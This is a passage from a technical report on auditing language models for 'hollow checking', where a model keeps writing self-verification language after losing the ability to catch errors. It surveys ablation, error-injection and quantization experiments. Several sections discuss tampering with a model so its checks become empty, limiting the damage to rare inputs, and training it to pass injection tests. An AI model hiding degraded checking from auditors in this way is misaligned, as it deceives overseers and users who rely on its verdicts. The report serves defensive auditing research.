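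The test used 300 puzzles that the intact model had solved and verified. With the three heads turned off, the model still found right combinations but almost always marked them as wrong. It then kept trying other combinations and, according to Lee and colleagues, would go on generating text indefinitely. Anyone using the model would notice this, and a program that measured only response length would detect it.

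The experiment raised the false-alarm rate *f* to nearly 100%. It couldn't show whether the detection rate *d* fell, because every test case had a right answer. The opposite failure, in which a model approves a wrong answer and stops, is more worrying. The researchers give a few examples of it, produced by steering the activations towards "solved", but they didn't test it systematically.

### Limits of the Countdown result

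Countdown answers are unusually easy to check because the question gives the number they must equal. Most reasoning problems don't give such a number, so to check an answer the model has to redo the work or draw on general knowledge. Lee and colleagues expect similar mechanisms for these problems but don't know where in the model they would be.

The rigid transcripts also limit what the experiment can show about hollow checking. An ordinary reasoning model announces a check, carries it out and gives a verdict, so it could keep announcing checks after they stopped working. The Countdown model writes only the verdict, so it has no separate checking language that could remain once the ability was gone.

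Self-checking was much harder to disable in a larger, general-purpose model. The researchers gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B five worked examples so that it would write in the same format, and turned off 351 of its 1,920 attention heads. The model usually rejected a right answer at first and then corrected itself, so it evidently had other ways of checking. In one case it marked 68 − 11 + 5 as "not 62", then wrote "Wait" and made a real correction, noting that the result was 62.

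Even in the small model, the three heads are not the whole mechanism. Other ways of ranking the heads produced different sets, including sets of 8, 12 and 17, that also disabled the check. An auditor who found the original three heads intact therefore couldn't conclude that the checking was intact.

*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) argues that turning off a head doesn't by itself prove that the head has a specific role, and that researchers need separate test cases and controls to rule out general disruption. Lee and colleagues compared their chosen heads with randomly selected ones, but random heads may just have less effect on the model in general. Lee's team also kept adding heads until the reported measure reached its maximum. However, the model could still do the arithmetic and find right combinations, so the damage seems fairly specific to checking.

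### Stopping rechecks in general reasoning models

Long and colleagues suppressed checking in general reasoning models to save computation, without changing the models' weights. When a small classifier detected a sentence that began a recheck, a program inserted a statement that the result needed no further checking. They tested three models on five sets of mathematics problems.

| Model | Average accuracy, normal | Average accuracy, rechecks suppressed | Change in transcript length |
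|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.0% | 79.6% | −11.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 66.7% | 64.2% | −11.0% |
| QwQ-32B | 82.9% | 81.2% | −12.7% |

The averages fell by only 1.4 to 2.5 points, so someone looking only at scores could easily have missed the change. The effect was larger on some tests. On MATH-500, for example, the DeepSeek model's share of wrong answers rose by more than a third, from 9.4% to 12.8%.

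In another version, the program stopped a recheck only if similar ones had rarely found an error. The transcripts were still 8% to 9% shorter on average, but two models scored slightly higher than normal and the third scored only 0.9 points lower. This suggests that a minority of the rechecks produced most of the benefit.

The experiment probably underestimates the harm from losing self-checking altogether. The program didn't interfere when a model rethought its whole approach, and it couldn't interrupt again for three steps after each interruption, so it would have let through any recheck that began in that gap. Unlike hollow checking, the intervention was also easy to see, because the transcript contained the inserted sentence and fewer completed checks.

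### The missing test case

Researchers regularly build models with hidden flaws to test methods of finding them. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 such models, each with one of 14 implanted behaviours, such as flattering the user or inventing citations about AI safety. None of the 14 involves self-checking.

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) catalogues the flawed models used in recent auditing research and introduces 13 more. None of these models has deliberately impaired self-checking. The closest is a reasoning model that underperforms on some mathematics questions, but this is explicit in its written reasoning, which would not be the case for a model that only appears to check its work.

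Lie detectors may not help either. Cooney and colleagues count a false statement as a lie only if the model believes it is false. A model that writes "yes, that is correct" despite an error may not have registered the error, in which case it has no contrary belief to detect.

AuditBench shows that hidden behaviours can be hard to identify even when they affect ordinary conversation. An investigating agent, allowed ten guesses per attempt, identified the implanted behaviour in 35.5% of attempts when it could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% when it also had the best additional tool. Hollow checking would probably be harder to find through conversation, since it matters only when the model has made a mistake.

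Something resembling hollow checking has appeared by accident, in research that wasn't trying to damage an existing ability. Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, found that reinforcement learning made very small models reflect often without faithfully reducing their verification errors. Like Wu and colleagues' models trained on synthetic mistakes, these models had learned to imitate checking better than they had learned to check.

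Deliberate misuse remains a conjecture. *Unveiling the Latent Directions of Reflection in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that reflection is easier to suppress than to induce and warns that attackers might exploit this, but it does not demonstrate such an attack.

Without an example of a model whose checking was deliberately hollowed out, nobody can say how often any proposed detector would catch one. The lack of an example doesn't show that hollowing is difficult, since the fine-tuning experiments suggest that models can learn the wording of a check separately from the ability to find errors, and few researchers seem to have tried to separate them on purpose.

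### When only some inputs are affected

*Rethinking Reasoning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviews research showing that a model can be modified so that its reasoning behaviour changes only on certain inputs. No study has demonstrated this for hollow checking, but an auditor has to consider the possibility because random tests could easily miss it.

Suppose a fraction *p* of inputs is affected. A random test misses the affected inputs with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent tests all miss them with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. So

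chance of including at least one affected input = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

A set of 1,000 tests has about a 63% chance of including at least one affected input if one input in 1,000 is affected, but only a 9.5% chance if one in 10,000 is. To raise the chance to 95%, the auditor would need about 3,000 tests in the first case and 30,000 in the second. These figures assume that the tests resemble the inputs the model receives in use. If the benchmark contains no inputs of the affected kind, running more of its questions won't find any.

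Including an affected input isn't enough, because the loss of checking has to change the answer. In the earlier example, both models got 80% of first answers right, and the share of wrong answers that ended up right (*dr*) was 0.60 for the sound model and 0.15 for the hollow one. On an affected input, the chance that the loss turns a right final answer into a wrong one is therefore

0.20 × (0.60 − 0.15) = 0.09.

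If one input in 1,000 is affected, 1,000 random tests have about a 9% chance of including at least one answer that is wrong because of the lost checking. Raising that chance to 95% would take roughly 33,000 tests.

Even then, the average score would hardly move, because one extra wrong answer in 1,000 lowers it by only 0.1 percentage points. For a model that gets about 80% right, the standard error on a 1,000-question test is about 1.3 points, so a 0.1-point drop would be indistinguishable from noise. Giving the original and suspect models the same questions removes some of that noise, but their answers can still differ by chance from one run to the next.

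An auditor can improve these odds by examining individual answers as well as the average, and by concentrating on the kinds of input where a missed error would do the most harm. Error injection would also help, because every test would then contain a mistake. If the repair rates stayed the same, a test on an affected input would expose the loss of checking 45% of the time instead of 9%. The auditor would still need to include an affected input among the tests.

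### Auditing at the precision people use

An audit can also miss a behaviour if the auditor tests a different version of the model from the one people use. Masud and Shefa (2026), in *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, showed how much this can matter for a harmless preference. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on number sequences from a copy of the model that had been told to prefer pandas. The sequences never mentioned pandas, but the fine-tuned model picked up the preference. As controls, they trained other copies on sequences from a model without that instruction.

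They then asked each model for its favourite animal in 50 different ways and measured the probability that it would answer "panda". They repeated the measurement after quantizing the weights with two common methods, HQQ and NF4. The two figures in each cell of the third column come from separate training runs.

| Weights | Controls | Models with the preference |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 17.3% | 53.1%, 55.8% |
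| 8-bit, HQQ | 17.1% | 56.5%, 56.9% |
| 4-bit, HQQ | 16.9% | 60.9%, 66.9% |
| 4-bit, NF4 | 18.1% | 27.9%, 29.5% |

At 8 bits, the preference was close to its original strength. At 4 bits, HQQ strengthened it to about 1.3 times the original and NF4 weakened it to about 0.3 times, measured as the gap between the fine-tuned models and the controls. An auditor who tested only the 16-bit model could therefore have underestimated or overestimated the preference in the quantized one.

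The two methods' rounding errors differed in overall size by only about 4%. The strength of the preference depended on which weights moved and in which direction. When Masud and Shefa shuffled HQQ's rounding errors within small groups of weights, keeping their sizes the same, it ranged from 0.22 to 1.58 times the original. Knowing that a model runs at 4 bits, or even how large its rounding errors are, is therefore not enough to predict how it will behave.

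Masud and Shefa conclude that safety audits should test the exact quantized weights that people will use. Their evidence comes from one model and one preference, and they didn't study self-checking. The instability may also depend on how a model acquired the behaviour. When they trained models on text that openly expressed a liking for pandas, neither 4-bit method changed the preference much. They couldn't tell whether the difference came from the kind of training text or from how much training changed the weights.

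No one has measured whether self-checking would be as unstable as the covertly learned preference or as steady as the openly learned one. Until someone does, an auditor has good reason to test for hollow checking on the weights as deployed, including their quantization, and to repeat the test if the weights or the quantization method changes.

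## Injecting errors to see whether the model catches them

Researchers who study ordinary transcripts have to wait for the model to make a mistake, and two models rarely make the same one. Injecting errors puts a mistake in every test and lets researchers give two models exactly the same error.

### The protocol

The experiments differ in detail but mostly follow the same five steps.

1. Choose problems that the model normally solves. Otherwise a wrong answer may only mean that the problem was too hard.
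2. Take a correct transcript, divide it into steps and choose one to alter.
3. Put a known error in that step and delete everything after it.
4. Let the model continue as if it had written all the text so far. Researchers call this prefilling.
5. Compare the final answer with the right one, and read the continuation to see whether the model mentioned the error.

Suppose the altered transcript for 17 × 24, the multiplication from the start of the report, correctly gives 17 × 20 as 340 but gives 17 × 4 as 58 instead of 68. The model might continue in any of these ways.

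| Outcome | Continuation | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Stated correction | "Wait, 17 × 4 is 68, not 58. The total is 408." | 408 |
| Silent recovery | "Adding 340 and 68 gives 408." | 408 |
| Error propagation | "Adding 340 and 58 gives 398." | 398 |

The model might also write "Wait, let me verify that. 340 plus 58 is 398. Yes, that is correct." This counts as error propagation because the answer is wrong, but it is also what hollow checking looks like. To find hollow checking, an experimenter therefore has to record checking language separately from the outcome.

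Silent recovery is harder to interpret. The model may have noticed that the 58 was wrong and replaced it, or it may have worked out 17 × 24 without using the altered step. Readers can't tell which happened from the text alone, but *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) looks inside the model for signs of hidden correction.

### Harder problems, more propagation

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, use a version of the protocol they call continuation-based causal testing to learn when a model's written reasoning determines its answer. If the model carries an inserted error through to the end, its answer depended at least partly on the written reasoning.

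They gave Google's Gemma-2-9B 11,390 questions from three benchmarks, including GSM8K (grade-school mathematics problems) and BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks), and kept the 7,691 that it answered correctly in at least three steps. On GSM8K, they changed a number or an arithmetic operation. On the other two, they inserted verbal errors, such as confidently asserting a wrong answer or ruling out the right one. They placed the errors a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through and classified 21,238 continuations.

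| Benchmark | Accuracy without errors | Silent recovery | Stated correction | Error propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The harder the benchmark was for the model, the more often the error reached the answer. The model can recover the right number from an easy question without relying much on the altered step, but on a hard problem it depends on the intermediate results it has written down.

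Jia and Mu had also used different kinds of error on different benchmarks, so they ran the missing combinations. Errors in words propagated in only 6.5% of GSM8K continuations, so the use of numerical errors didn't explain GSM8K's low rate. Numerical errors propagated in 64.5% of continuations on BIG-Bench Hard's multistep arithmetic, 16 times their rate on GSM8K. The size of the numerical error hardly mattered on multistep arithmetic, where the rate was 68.1% when Jia and Mu added one to a number and 66.4% when they doubled it.

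In a regression on 28,584 continuations, difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the explained variation and the type of error for 0.8%. This probably understates the importance of the type of error. On multistep arithmetic, errors expressed in words propagated only 18.6% of the time, 46 percentage points less often than numerical errors. But the regression included multistep arithmetic as a separate, hardest level with only numerical errors, so the estimated effect of difficulty included part of the effect of using numbers.

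The better evidence comes from comparing subjects within MMLU, which all had the same question format and the same kinds of error. The propagation rate was 7.5% in high-school psychology, where the model was normally 93% accurate, and 52.2% in college mathematics, where it was normally 36% accurate.

When a problem is near the limit of what the model can solve, any edit to its reasoning might turn a right answer into a wrong one, so some of the propagation on hard problems may not be a failure to catch the error. A harmless edit at the same point would have shown how often this happens, but Jia and Mu don't report one. They did find that wrong continuations reused more of the inserted words and numbers than silent recoveries did, so at least some of the wrong continuations followed the error.

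### Stated or silent?

A program can usually check a final answer, but deciding whether a model stated a correction takes judgment. Suppose the problem says that someone buys three apples, the altered step says seven, and the continuation uses three without comment. Under the instructions that Jia and Mu gave their judge, a Claude Haiku model, this counted as a correction. A stricter version required the model being tested to show that it had noticed the error.

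The judge reclassified the 15,336 continuations in which the error did not propagate, using four versions of the instructions. The share labelled silent recovery ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%, depending on the version. The propagation rate could not change, because it depends on the final answer and the judge reread only these continuations.

Two people then labelled 500 continuations independently. They agreed on every case of error propagation and on 97.4% of cases overall. They changed 86 of the 119 original "stated correction" labels in this sample to "silent recovery". The 36.3% for stated corrections on MMLU is therefore probably much too high.

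The propagation rates also contain errors. In a special sample of 35 BIG-Bench Hard continuations labelled as propagation, 14 had reached the right answer, but the scoring program had misread it. In a small random sample from the same benchmark, people found propagation in 6 of 25 cases, compared with 11 in the original labels. They found it in 4 of 27 cases on MMLU and none of 8 on GSM8K. The order of the benchmarks stays the same, but the 40.9% rate for BIG-Bench Hard is probably too high.

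A claim that a suspect model states fewer corrections than it used to is only as reliable as the judge's instructions. The model's recovery rate, the share of injected errors after which it still reaches the right answer, is a safer measure.

An experimenter can also test the judge before relying on it. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) describes a test that uses five versions of each of 720 correct solutions. One version is unedited, and the other four corrupt the reasoning or the final answer. One of the corrupted versions replaces the right number with a wrong one throughout, so the solution is consistent but wrong. If a judge passes corrupted reasoning whenever the answer is right, it is checking only the answer.

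Jia and Mu repeated the main experiment on other models. Llama-3.1-8B propagated more errors than Gemma on all three benchmarks, including 65.5% on the hardest. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B propagated 5.1%, 2.7% and 16.8% of errors on the same benchmarks. Jia and Mu attribute its low rates to reinforcement learning, although it is a distilled model. They inserted the errors into the solution that the model writes after it finishes thinking, so the model may still have been able to use its earlier reasoning.

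### Seven ways to disturb a transcript

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, disturbed the thinking itself. They tested nine reasoning models on 600 mathematics, 231 science and 326 logic problems that all the models had solved.

The researchers disturbed each transcript in seven ways. Two were harmless changes that either added a correct step written by another model or reworded everything so far. Two inserted noise, either random characters or a paragraph from Wikipedia. The other three inserted misleading text, which was a wrong step, a made-up mathematical fact or the start of reasoning about an unrelated topic. The researchers applied each disturbance 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the way through, and had the model continue eight times. They counted the model as robust on a problem if at least five of the eight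 answers were right.

Most models were close to perfect in most conditions. Early disturbances did more harm than late ones, and the smallest model, with 1.5 billion weights, did worst. Two of the strongest models stayed above 99% even after five wrong steps separated by some of their own reasoning.

These rates are far higher than Gemma's on BIG-Bench Hard, but the results are compatible. Every model, including the one with 1.5 billion weights, had to solve every problem, so the problems were easy for the larger models. A reference model that nearly always recovers makes a good baseline because any fall in the recovery rate will be easy to see. However, on such easy problems a model may recover without checking anything.

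The models often wrote "wait" right after a disturbance, so von Recum and colleagues had a language model classify whether each of the next 20 sentences expressed doubt. In undisturbed transcripts, 15.3% of sentences did. The share rose sharply after noise or misleading text and returned to normal within about five sentences. The share was also slightly higher in transcripts that went on to reach the right answer.

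One model also expressed doubt when the researchers inserted a correct step from another model. It wrote "Wait, actually, that's correct" and carried on. Unfamiliar text seems to be enough to trigger the phrase, even without an error.

Rewording had the opposite effect. It kept the content but removed much of the hedging, so only 6.8% of sentences in the reworded part expressed doubt. The models continued in the same style, expressing doubt in 7.6% of their sentences, and their accuracy fell more consistently than after any other disturbance. Three of the DeepSeek models also wrote transcripts that were about 60% shorter. von Recum and colleagues conclude that expressions of doubt help models recover. If so, fine-tuning that teaches a more assertive style could weaken self-checking as a side effect.

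Rewording changes more than the amount of doubt, though. It made one Nemotron model's transcripts more than three times as long. A more direct test on the logic problems added "Wait" after each disturbance. This raised the share of robust cases by 20.5 percentage points after an early switch to an unrelated topic, but by less than one point after a wrong step. The clearest benefit was therefore in getting back to the topic rather than in finding errors. However, there was little room for improvement after a wrong step, so the test doesn't show that doubt is useless there.

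### Wrong from the first step

A longer and more natural error is much harder for a model to recover from. Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, built the LaBoR benchmark, which pairs each problem with a wrong opening. They had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B start on 100 competition problems up to eight times each, and cut off each attempt when the model wrote "Alternatively". This produced 667 openings. They discarded those that already led to the right answer, and then those from which either that model or a related 14-billion-parameter model could recover. They kept one opening for each of the 53 remaining problems, with an average length of 1,355 tokens.

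They then gave these openings to eight reasoning models. The strongest, Qwen3-235B-A22B, scored 47.2% and was unaffected by the wrong opening. Most of the others scored 3.7 to 11.4 points lower than when they started from the question alone.

Two of the models, Skywork-OR1-32B and Light-R1-32B-DS, are fine-tuned versions of a third, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Both scored well above the original when they started from the question alone, but they lost 9.4 and 9.5 points when given a wrong opening, while the original lost 3.7. An auditor would worry about this pattern, in which fine-tuning raises the score but weakens recovery. However, the test had only 53 problems, so each fine-tuned model lost about five answers and the original lost about two. A model with a higher score also has more correct answers to lose. The comparison is a good reason to run a larger test, but it isn't evidence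 that fine-tuning harmed these models' checking.

In a related experiment, Liao and colleagues took a model's own correct summary of a solution, removed the sentences that stated the answer, and inserted the rest as the model's first step. In one version, they also changed the remaining mentions of the answer by 1 or 10. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B reached the right answer 94.8% of the time when it started from the correct version and 28.5% when it started from the altered one. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 71.4% and 37.0%.

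The same 7-billion-weight DeepSeek model recovered from nearly every intervention von Recum and colleagues tried. The results probably differ because a finished solution with a slightly wrong answer looks settled, and because the problems came from AIME, which is near the limit of this model's ability. A high recovery rate on one kind of injected error therefore doesn't guarantee a high rate on another.

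### Kinds of error

*Fragile Thoughts* (Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) compared five changes to partial solutions of GSM8K problems on 13 models, from Ministral 3B, with 3 billion weights, to large commercial models such as GPT-5.2. The table gives average accuracy.

| Change to the partial solution | Unchanged version | Changed version |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong equation | 96.4% | 78.4% |
| A switch of units, such as minutes to seconds | 94.8% | 86.2% |
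| A wrong equation attributed to the problem's author | 96.4% | 93.5% |
| Missing steps | 95.2% | 93.0% |
| Irrelevant additions | 97.8% | 97.4% |

Only the plain wrong equation lowered scores much, and mostly for small models. Gemma 3 4B fell from 95% to 39%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 98% without the error and 99% with it. The drop after a switch of units is partly a scoring problem, because some questions don't specify a unit, so 9,600 seconds is as correct as 160 minutes.

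A wrong equation is useful for testing self-checking because it gives the model an error to catch. Missing steps and irrelevant additions contain no such error, but they could serve as controls for how a model handles an odd-looking transcript.

The partial solutions came from the dataset, not from the models, and the models seem to have treated them as someone else's work. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, remarked that the partial solution had a typo. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, shows how much this can matter. Tsui placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, and compared how often the model then reached the right answer:

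blind spot = 1 − (success after an error in the model's own reply) / (success after the same error in the user's message).

A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its success rate at correcting an error falls when the error is in its own output rather than the user's message. For example, a model that corrects 80% of the user's errors and 28% of its own has a blind spot of 65%. The average across 14 models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%, so these models were often able to correct their own errors but didn't attempt to without the added word.

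Tsui also fine-tuned on 5,306 examples that contained corrections, which cut the blind spot by 76.0%. This shows that error injection can detect an improvement in self-correction caused by fine-tuning, so it should also detect a decline.

### Errors the models made themselves

As described earlier, models trained on synthetic errors often failed to notice natural ones. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (Theron, 2026) used natural errors from the start. Theron had four ordinary chat models make 15,200 attempts at mathematics problems and kept the problems that each model solved between 15% and 85% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 then located the first wrong step in each failed attempt, which produced 2,017 errors. On a set of 100 faulty solutions that people had already marked, it picked exactly the right step in 85.

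For a sample of these errors, Theron cut the transcript just after the wrong step and had the same model continue eight times. In another condition, Theron added a sentence beginning "Wait" to warn the model that the step probably contained an error. For comparison, the models also continued from transcripts without errors, cut at similar points.

| Model | Right answers after own error | Right answers after own error and a hint | Right answers from a sound start |
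|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.4% | 37.0% | 92.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.4% | 35.2% | 81.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 6.6% | 13.3% | 69.7% |
| Phi-4 | 3.0% | 43.0% | 93.8% |

Without a hint, the models recovered from few of their own errors. The hint helped all of them, Phi-4 the most, although Phi-4's figures come from only 25 errors. A model that recovers only with the hint can repair the error but failed to detect it. Running each error with and without a hint is therefore an easy way to estimate detection and repair separately.

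The models also had to state their confidence after every step. Their average confidence in the step with the error was between 95% and 99.9%, almost the same as in sound steps.

Theron also replaced the stated confidence with 10% and instructed the models to re-examine their work whenever confidence fell below 50%. Llama then backtracked in 92.3% of continuations after a wrong step and 91.7% after a sound one. It reached the right answer in 32.5% of continuations after a wrong step, while its success rate after a sound step fell from 76.2% to 53.4%. The model was following an instruction, so this isn't evidence of damage. But anyone who tested it only on transcripts with errors would have mistaken this indiscriminate backtracking for good error detection.

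These models had no special reasoning training, and a reasoning model would probably do better. Tsui also found that models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of the natural errors they had left uncorrected, even when the errors appeared in the user's message.

### Comparing a suspect model with its reference

The findings above suggest several precautions for an auditor who uses error injection to compare a suspect model with its reference.

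The problems should be about equally hard for both models. Errors propagate more often on harder problems, so a suspect model that has become worse at mathematics will propagate more of them even if its checking is intact. For synthetic errors, the auditor could use problems that both models solve in at least seven of eight attempts. Natural errors are rare on such problems, so the auditor has to collect them from harder ones and should compare the models on problems where their success rates are similar.

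The auditor should inject both synthetic errors and natural mistakes from each model, and test both models on all of them. If the auditor used only the reference model's mistakes, the test would miss any new kind of mistake the suspect model had started to make.

Each injected error needs a clean control, which is the same transcript cut at the same point without the error. The control shows how often each model raises a false alarm and how often it fails for reasons unrelated to the error. A harmless edit, such as rewording a correct step, would also show how the model reacts to unfamiliar text.

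A model can recover from fewer injected errors because it has got worse at solving problems in general. Suppose the reference reaches the right answer from 95% of clean starts and after 80% of errors, while the suspect does so from 78% and after 65%. The error reduces success by about a sixth in both cases (80/95 is 84% and 65/78 is 83%), so the test gives no sign that the suspect's checking in particular has suffered.

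The auditor should also record checking language, stated corrections and unfinished transcripts. Together these can distinguish several kinds of change.

| Suspect compared with reference | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Similar checking language, fewer recoveries from errors, similar results from clean starts | Hollow checking |
| Less checking language, similar recoveries from errors | A change of style |
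| Less checking language, fewer recoveries from errors, similar results from clean starts | An open loss of checking |
| Similar losses after errors and from clean starts | A general loss of ability |
| More doubt after errors and from clean starts, more right answers abandoned | Indiscriminate doubt, as in the heavily quantized DeepSeek model |

If the result looks like hollow checking, the hint can help locate the fault. If the suspect model recovers as well as the reference model once it has the hint, it has lost the ability to detect errors. If it still recovers less well, it has also lost some ability to repair them.

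### How many errors the test needs

The number of errors depends on how large a fall the auditor wants to notice. Suppose the reference model detects a share *p*₁ of the errors and the suspect a share *p*₂. If each model faces a separate sample, the number of errors needed per model is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false positive at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of noticing a real fall. For a fall from 80% to 65%, the calculation is

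*n* = 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.2275) / 0.0225 ≈ 136.

Injecting one error into each of 136 problems gives the auditor 136 errors. If the auditor instead waited for natural errors and they occurred in 10% of problems, each model would have to work through about 1,360 problems to produce as many, and someone would have to find the errors. Theron's yield was similar, at one usable error for every seven or eight attempts.

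Giving both models the same errors further reduces the number of errors needed, because the comparison then depends only on errors that one model catches and the other misses. If 20% of the errors are caught only by the reference and 5% only by the suspect, the difference is again 15 points, but about 85 errors are enough to detect it.

Eight continuations from one error give less information than one continuation from each of eight errors, because some errors are easier to catch than others. If the results for the same error have a correlation of 0.5, eight continuations are worth only about 1.8 independent tests. An auditor who needs 136 independent tests for each model would then need about 77 errors, rather than 17 (136 divided by eight).

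The clean controls need a similar sample size. Detecting a rise in false alarms from 5% to 15% would take about 138 clean transcripts per model, under the same assumptions and with separate samples.

These figures are for a single comparison. An auditor who wants separate results for easy and hard problems, or for synthetic and natural errors, needs about this many in each group. As long as the auditor can edit the model's transcript, the whole test would still be modest, with perhaps a few hundred errors and as many controls.

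### When the auditor can't edit the transcript

Most commercial services don't let users write text into the model's reasoning, so both Tsui and Liao and colleagues used mainly open models. Liao and colleagues also tried three commercial models by putting the wrong opening in the user's message, but the results didn't follow the main pattern. They warn that a model may take such text for part of the question. As the blind spot shows, models can also be much better at correcting a user's errors than their own, so a model with poor self-checking could easily pass a test that puts the error in the user's message.

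The company that runs the model could do the test itself or give an auditor special access. Otherwise, the auditor has to rely on errors the model makes naturally. That takes about ten times as many problems in the earlier example, and the service must show enough of the transcript to reveal where the errors are.

### Text that looks foreign

A model may also reject an inserted error because it doesn't look like the model's own writing. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) inserts errors into the openings of GSM8K solutions. QwQ 32B Preview, however, reached the right answer 66.4% of the time when the error was in an opening it had written, and only 24.0% of the time when another model had written the opening. It seems to have started checking itself only when the preceding text was in its usual style. DeepSeek-R1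 did about equally well in both cases, at 89.3% and 87.0%.

Text that a model didn't write can also make it more suspicious. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted opinions that models didn't hold, such as a preference for blockbuster games over independent ones. When asked whether any of its text had been inserted, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9% to 35% of the insertions and raised no false alarms. It often returned to its usual preference even when it didn't identify the insertion. A mismatch in style mainly affected whether models flagged the text, while a mismatch in opinion affected whether they returned to their usual preference.

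Smaller signs that a model recognizes its own text appear in its next-word predictions. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) found that chat models are more certain about the next word when they continue their own text than when they continue another model's. The effect was nearly absent in models with about 2 billion weights and strongest at about 70 billion.

This is a particular problem when comparing a suspect model with a reference model. If all the transcripts come from the reference model and fine-tuning has changed the suspect model's style, the transcripts will differ slightly from the suspect model's own writing, and that alone may make it recover more or less often. Testing both models on transcripts from each would expose the effect. A small edit to a model's own text is also less conspicuous than a whole step written by another author.

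### Remembered answers and rehearsed tests

A model that remembers the answer to a problem can reach it regardless of what the transcript contains. GSM8K dates from 2021 and MATH-500 has been in wide use for years, so silent recovery on either may be partly memory. Using new problems, or old ones with new numbers, avoids this. When Silver and colleagues changed the numbers, DeepSeek-R1 recovered from 80% of errors in its own openings, compared with 90% on the matching originals, although it solved the new versions at least as well without intervention. The other models showed no consistent drop, and the samples were small, so this is only a hint that memory helps with recovery.

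Someone could also train a tampered model to pass injection tests. Tsui's light fine-tuning, two passes over 5,306 examples, was enough to change how models respond to injected errors. The earlier experiments with synthetic errors suggest that such training may not carry over to natural mistakes, so a tampered model could do well on every published injection test and still miss its own mistakes. The best protection is to test with natural errors from the suspect model, because the tamperer can't simply copy them from a benchmark. The auditor should also keep the synthetic errors private and change them between audits.

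## Consistency checks: deleting, rewording and repeating the check

Error injection requires a way to edit the model's transcript and a stock of known mistakes. Consistency tests use whatever the model writes, with no planted error. An experimenter can delete or reword a written check and see whether the answer changes, or ask for a second verdict on the same solution and see whether it matches the first. However, a model can easily fail these tests even if its self-checking is intact, and can pass them when it is damaged.

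### Scoring a single step

*Can Aha Moments be Fake?* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a check that had almost no effect on the model's answer. The model has to find the side length of a regular octagon made by cutting the corners off a 10-inch square. It works out 4.142 inches and rounds to 4.14. It then writes "Wait", computes the same expression to more decimal places and gets 4.14 again.

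They measure the effect of each sentence with a True-Thinking Score. To score a sentence, they cut the transcript just after it and add "The final result is", which makes the model answer at once. They record the probability that the model gives to *y*\*, the answer it reached at the end of its full transcript. Then they change each number in the sentence by 1, 2 or 3 and record the probability again. If the sentence has no numbers, they delete it instead. Finally, they repeat the whole comparison with the numbers in all the earlier sentences altered as well. This gives two differences:

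*N* = *P*(*y*\* | earlier steps intact, step intact) − *P*(*y*\* | earlier steps intact, step altered)

*S* = *P*(*y*\* | earlier steps altered, step intact) − *P*(*y*\* | earlier steps altered, step altered)

True-Thinking Score = ½(|*N*| + |*S*|)

*N* measures whether the model needs the step when the rest of the working supports the answer. *S* measures whether the step can lead the model to the answer when the earlier numbers are wrong. For example, a transcript that ends in 408 might contain the sentence "17 × 4 is 68". With the earlier steps intact, the model might give 408 a probability of 0.99 after the original sentence and 0.97 after an altered one. With the earlier steps altered, the probabilities might be 0.40 and 0.10. The score would then be ½(0.02 + 0.30) = 0.16.

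Most real steps score far lower. On MATH, the larger dataset that MATH-500 is drawn from, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps scored 0.005 or less, as did about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's (about a trillion weights) and nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. On AIME problems, only 6.4% of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's steps scored above 0.3. Zhao and colleagues call the low-scoring steps "decorative".

Some of the low-scoring steps are self-checks, although most are ordinary calculations. Zhao and colleagues plot the share that are checks but don't list the values. They also don't give the share of checks that score low, which would be more useful for detecting hollow checking.

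A low score can also reflect good judgment. In one of the paper's examples, a model simplifies a trigonometric expression to cot *x* and then checks the result. Changing a 1 to a 4 and an exponent of 2 to 5 makes the check nonsensical, but the model's confidence in cot *x* changed by less than a hundred-billionth. A model that ignores a garbled check and keeps its right answer has done nothing wrong, but the score doesn't distinguish it from a model that ignores all its checks.

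Zhao and colleagues describe the score as a probe, not a definitive measure of a model's internal processing. It is better for finding steps whose wording the model doesn't use than for measuring whether the model catches errors. The check always comes from the model's original transcript, so the score can't show what the model would have written after a mistake.

### Deletion only matters after a mistake

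Most checks have nothing to correct. Suppose a model has worked out 17 × 24 and is about to check its answer.

| | Answer before the check is 408 (right) | Answer before the check is 398 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound check | 408 with the check, 408 without it | 408 with the check, 398 without it |
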